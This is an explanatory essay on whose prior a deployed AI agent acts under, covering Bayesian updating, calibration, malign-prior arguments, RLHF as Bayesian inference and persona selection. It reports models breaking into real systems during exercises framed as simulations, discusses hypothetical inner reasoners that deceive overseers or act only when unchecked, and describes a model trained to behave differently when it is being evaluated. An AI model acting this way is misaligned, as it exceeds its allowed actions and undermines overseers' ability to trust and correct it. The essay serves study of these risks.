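# Whose prior a deployed AI system acts under, and whether it can be audited

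## What it means for an AI system to act under a prior

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns to the possible answers to a question before considering the evidence. A statistician usually chooses a prior and writes it down so that others can dispute it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no written prior. Developers train them to predict text, much of it from the internet, and then to work as assistants or as agents that operate software for someone. The trained models still behave as if they began each task with expectations about who is asking, what setting they are working in and what tends to happen there.

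Those expectations matter most when the evidence is ambiguous and mistakes can do serious harm. For example, an agent may have to judge whether a computer it can reach is real or a simulated practice target. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during exercises whose prompts described a simulation.

### Bayes' rule and the real-or-simulated question

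Take an agent whose task is to break into a computer as a security exercise. Before looking closely, it gives "this machine is real" one chance in a hundred. Then it finds a log of customer orders with yesterday's date, and suppose that such logs turn up 20 times as often on real machines as on simulated ones. That factor of 20 is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how probabilities change with evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

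posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99, which gives a posterior (the probability after the evidence) of 20/119, or about 17%. An agent that started from even odds and found the same log would arrive at 20 to 1, or about 95%. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) gives the general form for evidence e and any finite list of hypotheses h: P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) P(h′), where the sum runs over all the hypotheses on the list.

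The low answer of 17% can be correct. If 100 of 10,000 target machines are real, and such a log is on 80 of the real ones and 396 of the 9,900 simulated ones, then 80 of the 476 machines with a log are real, or 17%. An agent that works among those machines should start with odds of 1 to 99 that a machine is real. The same agent will go badly wrong if someone moves it, with the same starting odds, to a place where half the machines are real.

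Bayes' rule yields only probabilities. As Wu points out, a model of decision has to add the available actions, the losses and a rule for responding before those probabilities determine conduct. For example, if finishing the exercise on a simulated machine earns 1 point and attacking a real one loses 3, attacking has a positive expected score whenever the probability of "real" is below one quarter. The agent at 17% attacks and the agent at 95% holds off, although both have the same log and the same possible gains and losses. If the loss rises to 10 points, the threshold falls to about 9% and both agents hold off. An observer can therefore infer little about an agent's prior from a single cautious act, even though there are theorems on which sufficiently consistent choices imply a prior.

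A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the sceptical agent's odds from 20:99 to 400:99, or about 80%, if the agent looks for one before it acts.

Equal odds are not a neutral fallback, because they depend on how the possibilities are divided. Wu recalls David Hume's example of a die with one mark on four faces and another mark on two. Each face is equally likely, but the first mark is twice as likely to come up as the second. Similarly, an agent that spreads its belief evenly over "real machine", "practice exercise", "graded test" and "replica of a company network" starts with a one-in-four probability that the machine is real, because three of the four entries are simulations.

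### Priors over environments

An agent needs hypotheses about how its environment will respond to its actions, such as whether anyone would lose a record if the agent deleted it. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes the standard construction. The designer picks a class of possible environments and gives each an initial weight. These weights are a prior over environments, and the agent updates them by Bayes' rule as it gains experience. Unlike in ordinary sequence prediction, each prediction may depend on the agent's own earlier actions.

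*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a prior w(ν) assigns a weight to each candidate environment ν. The average of the environments under these weights is a single "mixture environment". The idealised agent AIXI follows the policy that does best in this mixture, so the weights and the rewards together determine how it acts.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how far a prior's weights can lead an agent astray. They construct what they call a dogmatic prior. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, an agent with this prior is nearly sure that it will never receive any reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy. As long as the agent expects more than a tiny reward from following the policy, it may never explore, and so never collect the evidence that would refute the prior. Its estimate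 of how well its own policy does still converges to the truth, so the remaining error is all about actions it never tries. This is a worst case, and language models are not AIXI, but the result covers Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, and it shows that an agent can have a good record on familiar actions and still have a terrible prior.

### The effective prior

AIXI's prior is given explicitly by its weights w, and a few language models come close to this. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) specified a distribution over artificial languages and drew a new language from it for each training sequence. The model could predict the next symbol well only by inferring which language it was reading, so training pushed it towards Bayesian inference with that distribution as its prior.

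Nobody has such a file for the internet. A developer stores a description of a network and billions of numerical weights, which together turn the text so far into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). None of the weights is the probability that a target is real. That kind of probability appears only when a particular prompt runs through the network, so it also depends on the prompt's wording and evidence.

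The one partial exception is *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026). It reports that in four model families, a single direction in the space of the model's internal representations approximately reproduces the raw word frequencies of the training corpus, and that the model's predictions move closer to those frequencies as the context gets vaguer. But this is a prior over the next word, which is very different from a prior over environments.

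Researchers can work with an effective prior, which is the prior that best predicts a system's behaviour when one treats it as if it reasoned by Bayes' rule, whether or not it does. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) estimate such a prior by fitting a Bayesian stand-in to a model's output probabilities. They state that the result summarises the model's preferences and is not an object stored inside it. In their simplest experiment, they gave three small models strings of random letters and asked how far along the alphabet someone had shifted each string to encrypt it. Random letters favour none of the 26 possible shifts, so a model would favour some shifts over others only if it started with a preference. All three models did, and their preferences differed. Google's Gemma 3 4B concentrated on a single shift,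 which the researchers suggest may be because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3.

The experiment reveals the prior because the evidence is blank. Usually an observer sees only a posterior, which can have more than one explanation. An answer of 17% for "real" could come from an agent that started with prior odds of 1 to 99 and used the log properly, or equally well from one that started with odds of 1 to 5 and ignored the log. To tell these apart, someone has to vary the evidence and see how the answers change.

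*Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested whether models' numerical predictions change as Bayes' rule predicts. Meaningful variable names in the prompt served as the prior, and worked examples served as the evidence. The researchers fitted a Bayesian observer to predictions made with up to five examples, then used it to forecast how much the names would still influence predictions after 8, 12, 16 and 20 examples. For four of five models, the forecasts correlated with the observed values at 0.87 or higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 did not fit the pattern, so a model does not always meet the "as if" condition in the definition.

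### Pretraining, post-training and the prompt

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what follows, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual continuation more likely. The result is a base model. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story about a man who must recommend a former colleague for a job he wants himself, which no one could continue well without some model of his motives. Public descriptions of the training text are broad. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) adds that its crawlers may encounter most forms of publicly available online data. An outsider could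 not work out from these descriptions how often a machine that looked like a test in the training text actually was one.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. Developers supply dialogues and tasks and adjust the weights to make the responses they prefer more probable. Anthropic says it aimed for Sonnet 5 to behave in line with the values in its constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should act. It also pays workers to choose between answers, among other jobs. This stage can be read as more Bayesian updating, in which each training example is evidence about what sort of speaker is answering, and hypotheses that predicted the example become more probable. On this reading, the prior for one task can be the result of earlier evidence, a point Wu takes from work on hierarchical learning. Marks and colleagues find the literal version of this reading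 somewhat stronger than the evidence supports.

The prompt comes last, after the weights are fixed. It contains the deploying company's instructions, the user's request, and any documents or program outputs that arrive during the task. Its effect can be large. Marks and colleagues recount that, before post-training was standard, placing fourteen sample conversations before a request was enough to make a base model behave like a rudimentary assistant. Whether part of the prompt counts as prior or evidence depends on the question. If the question is what a log file shows, the prior includes everything before the log file, even a sentence in the prompt that calls the machine a simulation. If the question is what that sentence shows, the prior is whatever the model learned in training.

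### Whose prior it could be

The prior could most obviously belong to the people who wrote the training text, since models fall back on those writers' word frequencies and apparently on their habits with ciphers. But these people wrote to inform, sell or entertain, so how often something appears in their text is a poor guide to how often it happens. For example, people write far more about dramatic break-ins than about uneventful days on a server.

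The learning algorithm also shapes the prior, because many different predictors fit the same text and training selects one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) surveys theories in which the network's parameterisation and training dynamics bias that selection. The bias matters most in new situations, where the text doesn't settle what to predict. It is also the hardest contribution to attribute to a person, because engineers chose the optimiser, but hardly for what it would lead a system to assume about unfamiliar servers.

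Developers and their raters shape the prior through their choice of data, rewards and preferred answers. Some of this influence is deliberate, such as a constitution, and some is a by-product. For example, if every hacking exercise in post-training runs in a sandbox (an isolated practice environment), "this is a sandbox" becomes an expectation well supported by training, although nobody decided to teach it.

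Deployers and users also contribute more to the prior than they intend through the prompts they write. For example, when a user names a column of numbers, the name can shift a model's predictions as a prior would, even though the user only meant to label the data.

The last candidate is the Assistant, a character the model portrays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines this one. Formally, pretraining supplies a distribution over personas, training episodes update it, and the context at run time conditions it further. The system would then act on the expectations of the Assistant as the model portrays it. A character can also bring other beliefs about the world with it. For example, a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were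 the 19th century, with 38 states in the Union. Still, the character is hardly an independent source of expectations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training, which points back to the people who wrote the training text. Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains.

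These claims can all be partly right. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, contributions multiply. Suppose pretraining leaves a model with even odds that its situation is real, post-training in sandboxes divides those odds by 9, and a prompt that mentions a simulation divides them by 11. The final odds are 1 to 99, and no single party chose them. With a real model, the contributions would be harder to separate, because the effect of a prompt depends on the training that came before.

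### Calibration and what an average can hide

A posterior of 17% is calibrated if about 17% of the targets that look like this turn out to be real. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a calibrated predictor as one that is correct on a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p. The model may state its confidence in words or digits (verbalized confidence), or researchers may read it from the token probabilities. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

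Two scores are in common use, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of answers with similar confidence, averaged across groups in proportion to their size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

Suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence, four of them right, and five at 60%, three of them right. The 90% group has a gap of 10 points between confidence and accuracy and the 60% group has none, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The Brier score is (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.205. If the model instead assigns 70% to all ten answers, the ECE falls to zero because seven are right, but the Brier score gets slightly worse, at 0.21. The constant 70%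 gives no information about which answers to doubt. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes that the Brier score penalises this failure, while ECE does not.

However, Brier scores need a baseline. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses a guesser who knows nothing and always states 25% confidence on four-choice questions. This guesser scores 0.1875, better than the model with the ten answers, because the questions are different.

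Neither score protects against a more serious problem. Calibration is a "population-level property", as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense put it, and a population can contain very different kinds of case. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 targets and states 95% confidence each time that the target is simulated. If it is right 950 times, it is calibrated, even though the other 50 targets are real.

| Targets | Number | Stated probability of "simulated" | Simulated in fact | Brier score |
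|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar type | 980 | 95% | 948 (96.7%) | 0.03 |
| Unfamiliar type | 20 | 95% | 2 (10%) | 0.81 |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 950 (95%) | 0.05 |

The ECE over all 1,000 targets is zero. The agent is wrong on nine out of ten unfamiliar targets while stating 95% confidence, but underconfidence of less than two points on each of the 980 familiar targets exactly offsets this overconfidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of a related weakness: where accuracy is high, a system that is always highly confident can earn a deceptively low ECE. An auditor who sorts the targets by type will find the fault, but must first suspect that type matters and have enough unfamiliar targets with known answers. If the test set contains only familiar targets, no score on it will reveal the fault.

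## What pretraining supplies

An agent that meets an unfamiliar target still acts on some probability that the target is real. Much of the basis for that probability comes from pretraining. The training text contributes, and so does the learning algorithm, which picks up some patterns more easily than others.

The learning algorithm's influence is easiest to see when the training data fit more than one rule. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* gives the example of a classifier that learns dog breeds from labelled photographs in which every husky is on snow. The rules "huskies are big fluffy dogs that resemble wolves" and "lots of white pixels in the lower half means husky" both get every training photo right. A person would immediately favour the first rule. A network's architecture probably gives that rule no advantage, so the network may fail to recognise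 a husky on grass.

### The learning algorithm's prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that fitting a network to data creates a safety problem because it amounts to using the "wrong" prior. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that this prior is what a model expects before training, and that in practice it consists of inductive biases, which are tendencies to fit some functions rather than others.

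Enough data will arguably correct any prior that rules nothing out, and for a class of idealised priors this is a theorem. A prior P is universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is a constant c > 0 such that P(x) > c·Q(x) for all data x. Taking logarithms shows that P's total prediction loss exceeds Q's by less than log₂(1/c) bits, however much data there is. Any two universal priors therefore end up making nearly the same predictions.

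But the theorem limits only the total loss. If c is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, P can lose at most 1,000 bits more than Q, which is negligible when averaged over a trillion words. P loses only about 10 bits when it gives a probability of one in a thousand to something that then happens, so it could make a hundred such errors within that limit, and all of them could fall on the few unfamiliar cases that matter most. For this reason, Christiano puts little weight on universality when data are finite.

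Christiano then argues that a broad prior contains other priors. For example, a universal prior could be built on random programs in a terrible programming language, where every character has to appear ten times in a row. The most probable explanation of a long stretch of data may then start with a short interpreter for a better language and continue with a program in that language. The system would then predict using the better language's prior. Christiano thinks something similar would happen with realistic data, and that the inner program would often be a reasoner that works out which worlds are plausible and tries to predict well. On new questions, the system would then follow the inner reasoner's prior, which nobody chose.

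*Learning to Learn a Language* describes a network that works from a learned prior and shows no sign of an inner reasoner with goals. After training only on artificial languages, its 300-million-parameter model read Wikipedia in six real languages with its weights fixed. The model's loss fell from eight bits per byte, which is pure guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes. This prior came from the training distribution, whose settings the researchers chose by how well the model transferred to real language. Human judgment about real text therefore shaped the prior, even though the training data contained no real text.

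*Notes on Learning the Prior* describes two separate safety worries about a system's goals. The first concerns questions whose answers nobody can check. A system that answers them accurately and one that gives whatever answer would look best to its overseers can do equally well in training, and the latter may be simpler to learn. The other worry is that an inner reasoner with unrelated aims might predict well only as long as someone checks its predictions.

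The most extreme version concerns the Solomonoff prior, the universal prior that favours short programs. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) argues that many of these programs simulate whole universes, that agents will evolve in some of them, and that those agents would have reason to manipulate anyone who predicts with the prior. Cole Wyeth had dismissed this argument but partly accepts it in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), because Solomonoff induction does not include the assumption that it is run on a computer inside the world it predicts, and this omission could allow an attack. The attack also requires that the agents' universe be simple, that life evolve there fairly early, and that its inhabitants care about influencing other universes and have the computing power to simulate them in bulk. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not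 malign in practice.

A dispute in the comments under Wyeth's essay bears more directly on auditing. One commenter proposes a computable version of the prior, restricted to programs of bounded length and running time, and notes that it still guarantees a limit on total prediction error, much like the guarantee above. Another replies that this limit doesn't rule out an inner reasoner that waits as long as it likes before making the one false prediction that serves its ends. The reply seems right about what the guarantee covers, but the mathematics of universal priors can't settle whether ordinary training would ever produce such a reasoner. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* reports Christiano's view that networks without weight sharing are probably benign, because each step of computation then needs its own parameters. This offers limited reassurance about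 language models, since nearly all of them are transformers, which reuse the same weights at every position in the text.

### The proposal to learn a human prior

Christiano's remedy was to give the system a better prior from the start, namely a human one. In Barnes's simplified version, the aim is to find a set of background assumptions Z, such as written instructions for recognising each breed. People make two kinds of judgment. They rate how plausible Z is before seeing any data, and they say how probable a label y is for a single photo x if Z is true. Developers train models to imitate both judgments and then search for the Z that maximises

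log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over the labelled photos. Up to a constant, this is the logarithm of Bayes' rule. The white-pixel instruction and the wolf-like-dog instruction do equally well on the sum, so the human rating of plausibility decides between them. People then use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photos, and a network learns to imitate those labels on the rest. No network has to make the leap from snow to grass, because human judgment makes it.

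The scheme would make it unusually clear whose prior a system has, namely that of the people who did the rating. However, Barnes calls it a research proposal more than an algorithm, and the objections to it are serious.

The most basic problem is size. To compete with an ordinary network, Z has to contain everything the network would have learned, which is far more than anyone can read. This may not matter for a single photo, since a person needs only the part about similar dogs. But someone also has to judge how plausible Z is as a whole. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that this quickly becomes unmanageable: if Z makes a thousand independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 0.004%. Real claims aren't independent, so the actual probability depends on how they are related.

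Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, considered whether people could judge small groups of claims and combine the results. If a model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about tomatoes through hundreds of tiny changes, each sentence is strongly related to many neighbouring sentences, and there is no natural place to divide them into groups. Judging pairs of claims isn't enough either, because the probabilities of the pairs don't determine the probability that all the claims are true. For example, when a four-sided die is rolled, any two of the claims "it is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4" are both true with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the last claim is replaced with "it is 2 or 3", every pair still has probability 1/4, but the three claims can't all be true.

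Christiano later came to think that Z would need to look much like the structure of the ordinary network itself. *Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that the plan may then amount to interpretability, the attempt to understand a trained network from its internals. A good Z also would not remove the worry about hidden aims, because a network that imitates human judgments during training might do so only as a means to something else.

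### How text becomes a prior

We can derive the text's contribution exactly, at least for an ideal model. Suppose each training document comes from one of several sources, such as tutorials, incident reports or novels. Source k supplies a share w_k of the documents and produces an opening x with probability p_k(x). Given x, the model assigns a probability q(y | x) to each possible next token y. Its loss is −log q(y | x) for the token that follows.

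Among all the documents that begin with x, let p(y | x) be the fraction that continue with y. The average loss after x is

−Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

with the sum over all y. The term H(p) is the entropy of the continuations, which no model can change. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. So the model with the lowest possible loss reproduces p(y | x), and for a mixture of sources that works out as

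p(y | x) = Σ P(k | x) p_k(y | x), with P(k | x) = w_k p_k(x) / Σ w_j p_j(x).

The formula for P(k | x) is Bayes' rule, with the shares w_k as the prior. The whole expression is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the sources' predictions, weighting each by how probable that source is given the text so far.

For example, suppose that 90% of the documents containing computer sessions are tutorials on practice machines and 10% are records of real break-ins. A certain opening line appears in 2% of the tutorials and 6% of the break-in records. After that line, the probability that the document is a tutorial is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.006), or 75%. If the next word is "flag" (the planted token that proves success in an exercise) in 40% of such tutorials and 4% of such break-in records, the model minimises its loss by giving "flag" a probability of 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.04, or 31%.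 A model that memorised frequencies would make the same prediction as one that reasoned about sources, so training would reward them equally.

This explains why a next-word predictor can behave as if it had a prior over situations. The connection is loose, though, because the prior is over kinds of document, and a convincing story about a server can read just like a true record of one. The split into sources also isn't unique, since different sources mixed in different proportions can produce the same distribution of text. An opening that appears once in a trillion words adds almost nothing to the average loss, so training hardly penalises a model that handles it badly, and the model's behaviour on such openings depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases.

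### Concepts and worked examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same reasoning to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In their example, the prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then begins "Marie Curie was", and OpenAI's GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability. On their account, the model has learned from encyclopaedia biographies that a name tends to be followed by a nationality and then an occupation, and the examples show that this pattern applies. A Stanford AI Lab article on the theory describes the prompt as "locating" a concept the model already has.

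Formally, each training document has a hidden concept θ, drawn from a prior p(θ), that governs how its text unfolds. The prediction is

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ,

which is the mixture formula above with a continuous range of sources. If each example makes the right concept twice as probable relative to a given rival, ten examples multiply the odds by 1,024. That is enough to overcome a prior of 1,000 to 1 against it. A concept to which the prior gives zero weight never recovers, however many examples there are.

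The proof needs strong assumptions. The model must match the pretraining distribution exactly. Each document must come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. The prompt's concept must be among those in pretraining, and every unseen state must be reachable under it. There are also conditions on the separators between examples and on how examples begin, because a prompt jumps between examples in ways that pretraining documents don't, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The main result then holds if each example distinguishes the right concept from every other concept by more than the error these jumps introduce. The result concerns error in the limit of infinitely many examples, but real prompts contain a finite number.

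In experiments on artificial data built to fit the framework, larger models learned better from examples than smaller ones, even when their pretraining loss was the same. The theory leaves out this effect of model size. The effect suggests that the training text isn't the only source of a model's prior, and that two models that predict the text equally well can differ in how they treat an unusual prompt.

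### Seen tasks or a broader range

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied how small transformers trained from scratch respond to prompts from tasks that were not in training. In their simplest setting, a task is an urn that contains several types of ball in fixed proportions. The researchers drew urns at random from all possible mixtures and trained a network to predict the next ball in sequences from those urns only. They did the same with linear regression problems and with a task of matching noisy items to labels. Across the experiments, the number of training tasks ranged from 4 to 4,096, and most training runs lasted 100,000 steps.

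Each network was compared with two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the training tasks, while the generalizing predictor's prior covers the whole distribution from which those tasks were drawn. Suppose each task is an urn with eight types of ball, and the first four draws are all red. The generalizing predictor adds one ball of each type to the count, so it puts the chance of another red at 5/12, or 42%. The memorizing predictor averages over the urns used in training. If the reddest of those is 30% red, its estimate will never exceed 30%, even after a thousand red balls in a row.

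With few training tasks, the networks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and with many they behaved like the generalizing one. Longer training pulled the other way. At intermediate numbers of tasks, a network first generalized and later went over to memorizing, so more training made it worse on new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues account for both effects with one equation for the log-odds of memorizing over generalizing:

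η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − C.

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better the memorizing predictor fits the training tasks, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. Early in training, the simpler, generalizing predictor is favored because the penalty outweighs the memorizing predictor's better fit, but this eventually reverses as N grows. More tasks make the memorizing predictor more complex and delay the switch to it, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. To look for the switch in the urn setting, the researchers trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512.

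The equation has only three fitted constants for each setting, and it matched the networks' predictions closely, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, agreement of 0.92 for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. The constants were fitted to 80% of the combinations of number of tasks and training time, with the rest held back as a check.

This is good evidence that a network's effective prior depends on the variety of its training tasks and the length of its training, as well as on what the tasks contain. Networks with wider internal layers also memorized more, which is a little worrying given how large deployed models are. But the results are much weaker evidence about language models, because two predictors explained nearly all of the behavior in these experiments, whereas internet text would allow countless intermediate ones. The fitted equation also covers only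 sequences from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave its extension to unseen tasks for later work. If an agent did behave like the memorizing predictor, it would treat a new kind of computer system as a mixture of the systems it had encountered in training, and further evidence would change only the proportions. Direct tests are needed to establish whether large models update correctly on what they read.

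### Frequency in text and frequency in the world

Even a model that learned the training text perfectly would have learned how often people write about things. Suppose a company's servers raise 10,000 alarms, of which 10 are real break-ins. Staff write up five of the break-ins and five of the 9,990 false alarms, perhaps because those five were funny. A reader of the write-ups would conclude that half of all alarms are real, when the true figure is one in a thousand. In odds form,

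odds in text = odds in the world × relative rate of writing.

In this example, there are 999 false alarms for every break-in, but a break-in is 999 times as likely to be written up, so the two appear equally often in text. Researchers call this mismatch between text and the world reporting bias.

How much harm this bias does depends on why people write. If they write only because of what happened, as in this example, the text exaggerates the odds of a break-in but describes break-ins and false alarms accurately. A model's likelihood ratios could then be right, and dividing its odds by 999 would correct its answers. If people write because of some visible detail, such as a strange error message, the bias disappears once the model has seen that detail, because real and false alarms with that message are equally likely to be written about. The bias is most harmful when both the outcome and the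 details affect what gets written. Break-in stories may, for example, leave out the dull log entries that real break-ins also produce. A model would then learn to treat dull logs as a sign that nothing is wrong, and correcting its base rate wouldn't help.

It's unclear which way pretraining biases an agent that has to tell real machines from practice ones. News reports cover real break-ins and ignore most exercises. But the balance may be reversed at the level of detail an agent sees, because hobbyists publish step-by-step walkthroughs of practice machines, while companies usually have reason to keep records of their break-ins private. The same model could therefore overestimate how often attacks are real when it discusses the news and underestimate it when it reads a terminal.

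Biographies, the example Xie and colleagues chose, are similarly skewed. An encyclopaedia has many entries on physicists and few on cashiers, so a model completing "She worked as a" in an encyclopaedia's style should favour "physicist" over "cashier". It would be a mistake to apply those proportions to a stranger who asks for career advice.

Some populations also write far more than others. English is the first language of about one person in twenty, but around two-fifths of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, are in English. English-language sources therefore have a large share w_k in the mixture formula. A prompt in Yoruba removes most of that weight, since English sources rarely produce Yoruba text. The model then relies on sources that made up little of its training data, so the learning algorithm's inductive biases have more influence.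 A prompt in English from a user in Lagos is harder to handle, because it may contain nothing that shifts weight away from sources that reflect what is usual in Ohio.

Developers have some control over this part of the prior because they can change the shares by filtering, repeating or adding documents. But changing the proportions of existing documents can't fully correct for the ones nobody wrote. To calculate the factor of 999 in the alarm example, someone would need a count of all the false alarms, including the 9,985 that don't appear in the text.

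## What post-training changes

Developers can still change the prior after pretraining, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Workers compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which response they would prefer, and the developers adjust the language model until its responses score well. The language model picks up both what the workers know and what they like, and the two are hard to separate.

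### Reward in the place of evidence

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model that the training started with. Let π₀(x) be the probability that this starting model gives to a response x, π(x) the probability that the model in training gives it, and r(x) the reward. Training looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

E[r(x)] is the average reward over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence here measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and the positive number β sets how much reward each unit of distance costs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible π is

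π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one step. Written in terms of π*, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term is constant, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

This has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model plays the prior, exp(r(x)/β) plays the likelihood, and π* is the posterior.

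Suppose the base model answers some question with a hedge 70% of the time and with confidence 30% of the time. Raters give the hedge a reward of 0 and the confident answer a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The hedge keeps its weight of 0.70, because exp(0) is 1. The weight of the confident answer rises from 0.30 to 0.30 × exp(2), or about 2.22. Dividing by Z, which is 2.92, gives the confident answer a probability of 76%. Its odds have risen by a factor of 7.4, as they would after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7.4, even though the model has learned nothing about the subject.

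Rewards can also convey facts. Korbak and colleagues consider a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive. With β = 1, π* is then the starting model's distribution over responses, given that the response is inoffensive. Similarly, a reward equal to the log-probability that a response is true would condition the model on truth. But raters can supply such a reward only for answers they can check. For other answers, training conditions the model on the raters' approval. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar problem with a system that predicts what a camera in a vault will show. Its user can ask for futures in which the camera shows a diamond, but in some of those futures a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens.

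An auditor who had both models and knew β could solve the formula for the difference in reward. In the example, 0.5 × log 7.4 gives the difference of 1. That would show how strongly the raters favoured confidence but not why, because a rater who knew that the confident answer was right would produce the same result as one who merely disliked hedging.

The raters also disagree with each other. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which pairs of raters agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Most RLHF studies of that time recruited raters only in the United States, or only in the United States and Southeast Asia.

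In one experiment, a model's preferences appear to have shifted its prediction of a coin flip, for which the correct probability is known. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user flipping a coin, cut off just before the result. If the coin lands heads, the model will work out a probability with dice, which is among its favourite tasks. If it lands tails, the model will help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. The experiment does not test the formula, and completing a user's sentence differs from estimating a risk before acting. Still, it is the most direct evidence here that post-training can cause a model's preferences to influence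 its predictions.

### Weak penalties and actual training runs

The size of β determines how much of the prior remains. In the hedge example, a β of 5 leaves the confident answer at 34%, and a β of 0.1 raises it to 99.99%. If developers drop the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response earns the most reward, and the starting model's odds no longer affect the solution. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because without the penalty the objective does not reward variety. Researchers have seen milder forms in translation, summarisation and code generation, where models became repetitive and less fluent.

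The base model would still have some influence on such a run, because training can reward only the responses that the model produces. But that influence would depend on the details of the search, and Bayes' rule would no longer describe it.

The formula also describes an optimum, which a real training run may not reach. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) accepts that RLHF amounts to conditioning in the limit, but says that seeing models trained this way in practice as conditioned base models is a separate and stronger claim. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure of that claim too. The Bayesian view does not explain some regularities in real runs, such as reward growing roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak also points out that the objective does not explicitly encourage a model to state uncertainty that matches its error rate, and researchers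 have measured losses of calibration after post-training.

### Which character is answering

The formula covers the prompts that developers train on. A deployed agent mostly meets other prompts, and the persona selection model is an account of what happens there. Let c be a possible character for the Assistant, and suppose that training teaches the response y to the prompt x. Then

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) P(y | x, c).

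Training a model on a response makes characters who would have given that response more probable, along with the rest of their behaviour. This would explain why a model trained on archaic bird names later answered as if it were the 19th century, since a writer who uses such names is more likely to have lived then.

Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. In a related experiment, the training of a model called Llama Nemotron included documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program handles) only when it is being evaluated. The model then added type hints when researchers told it that it was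 being evaluated, or when it could infer this.

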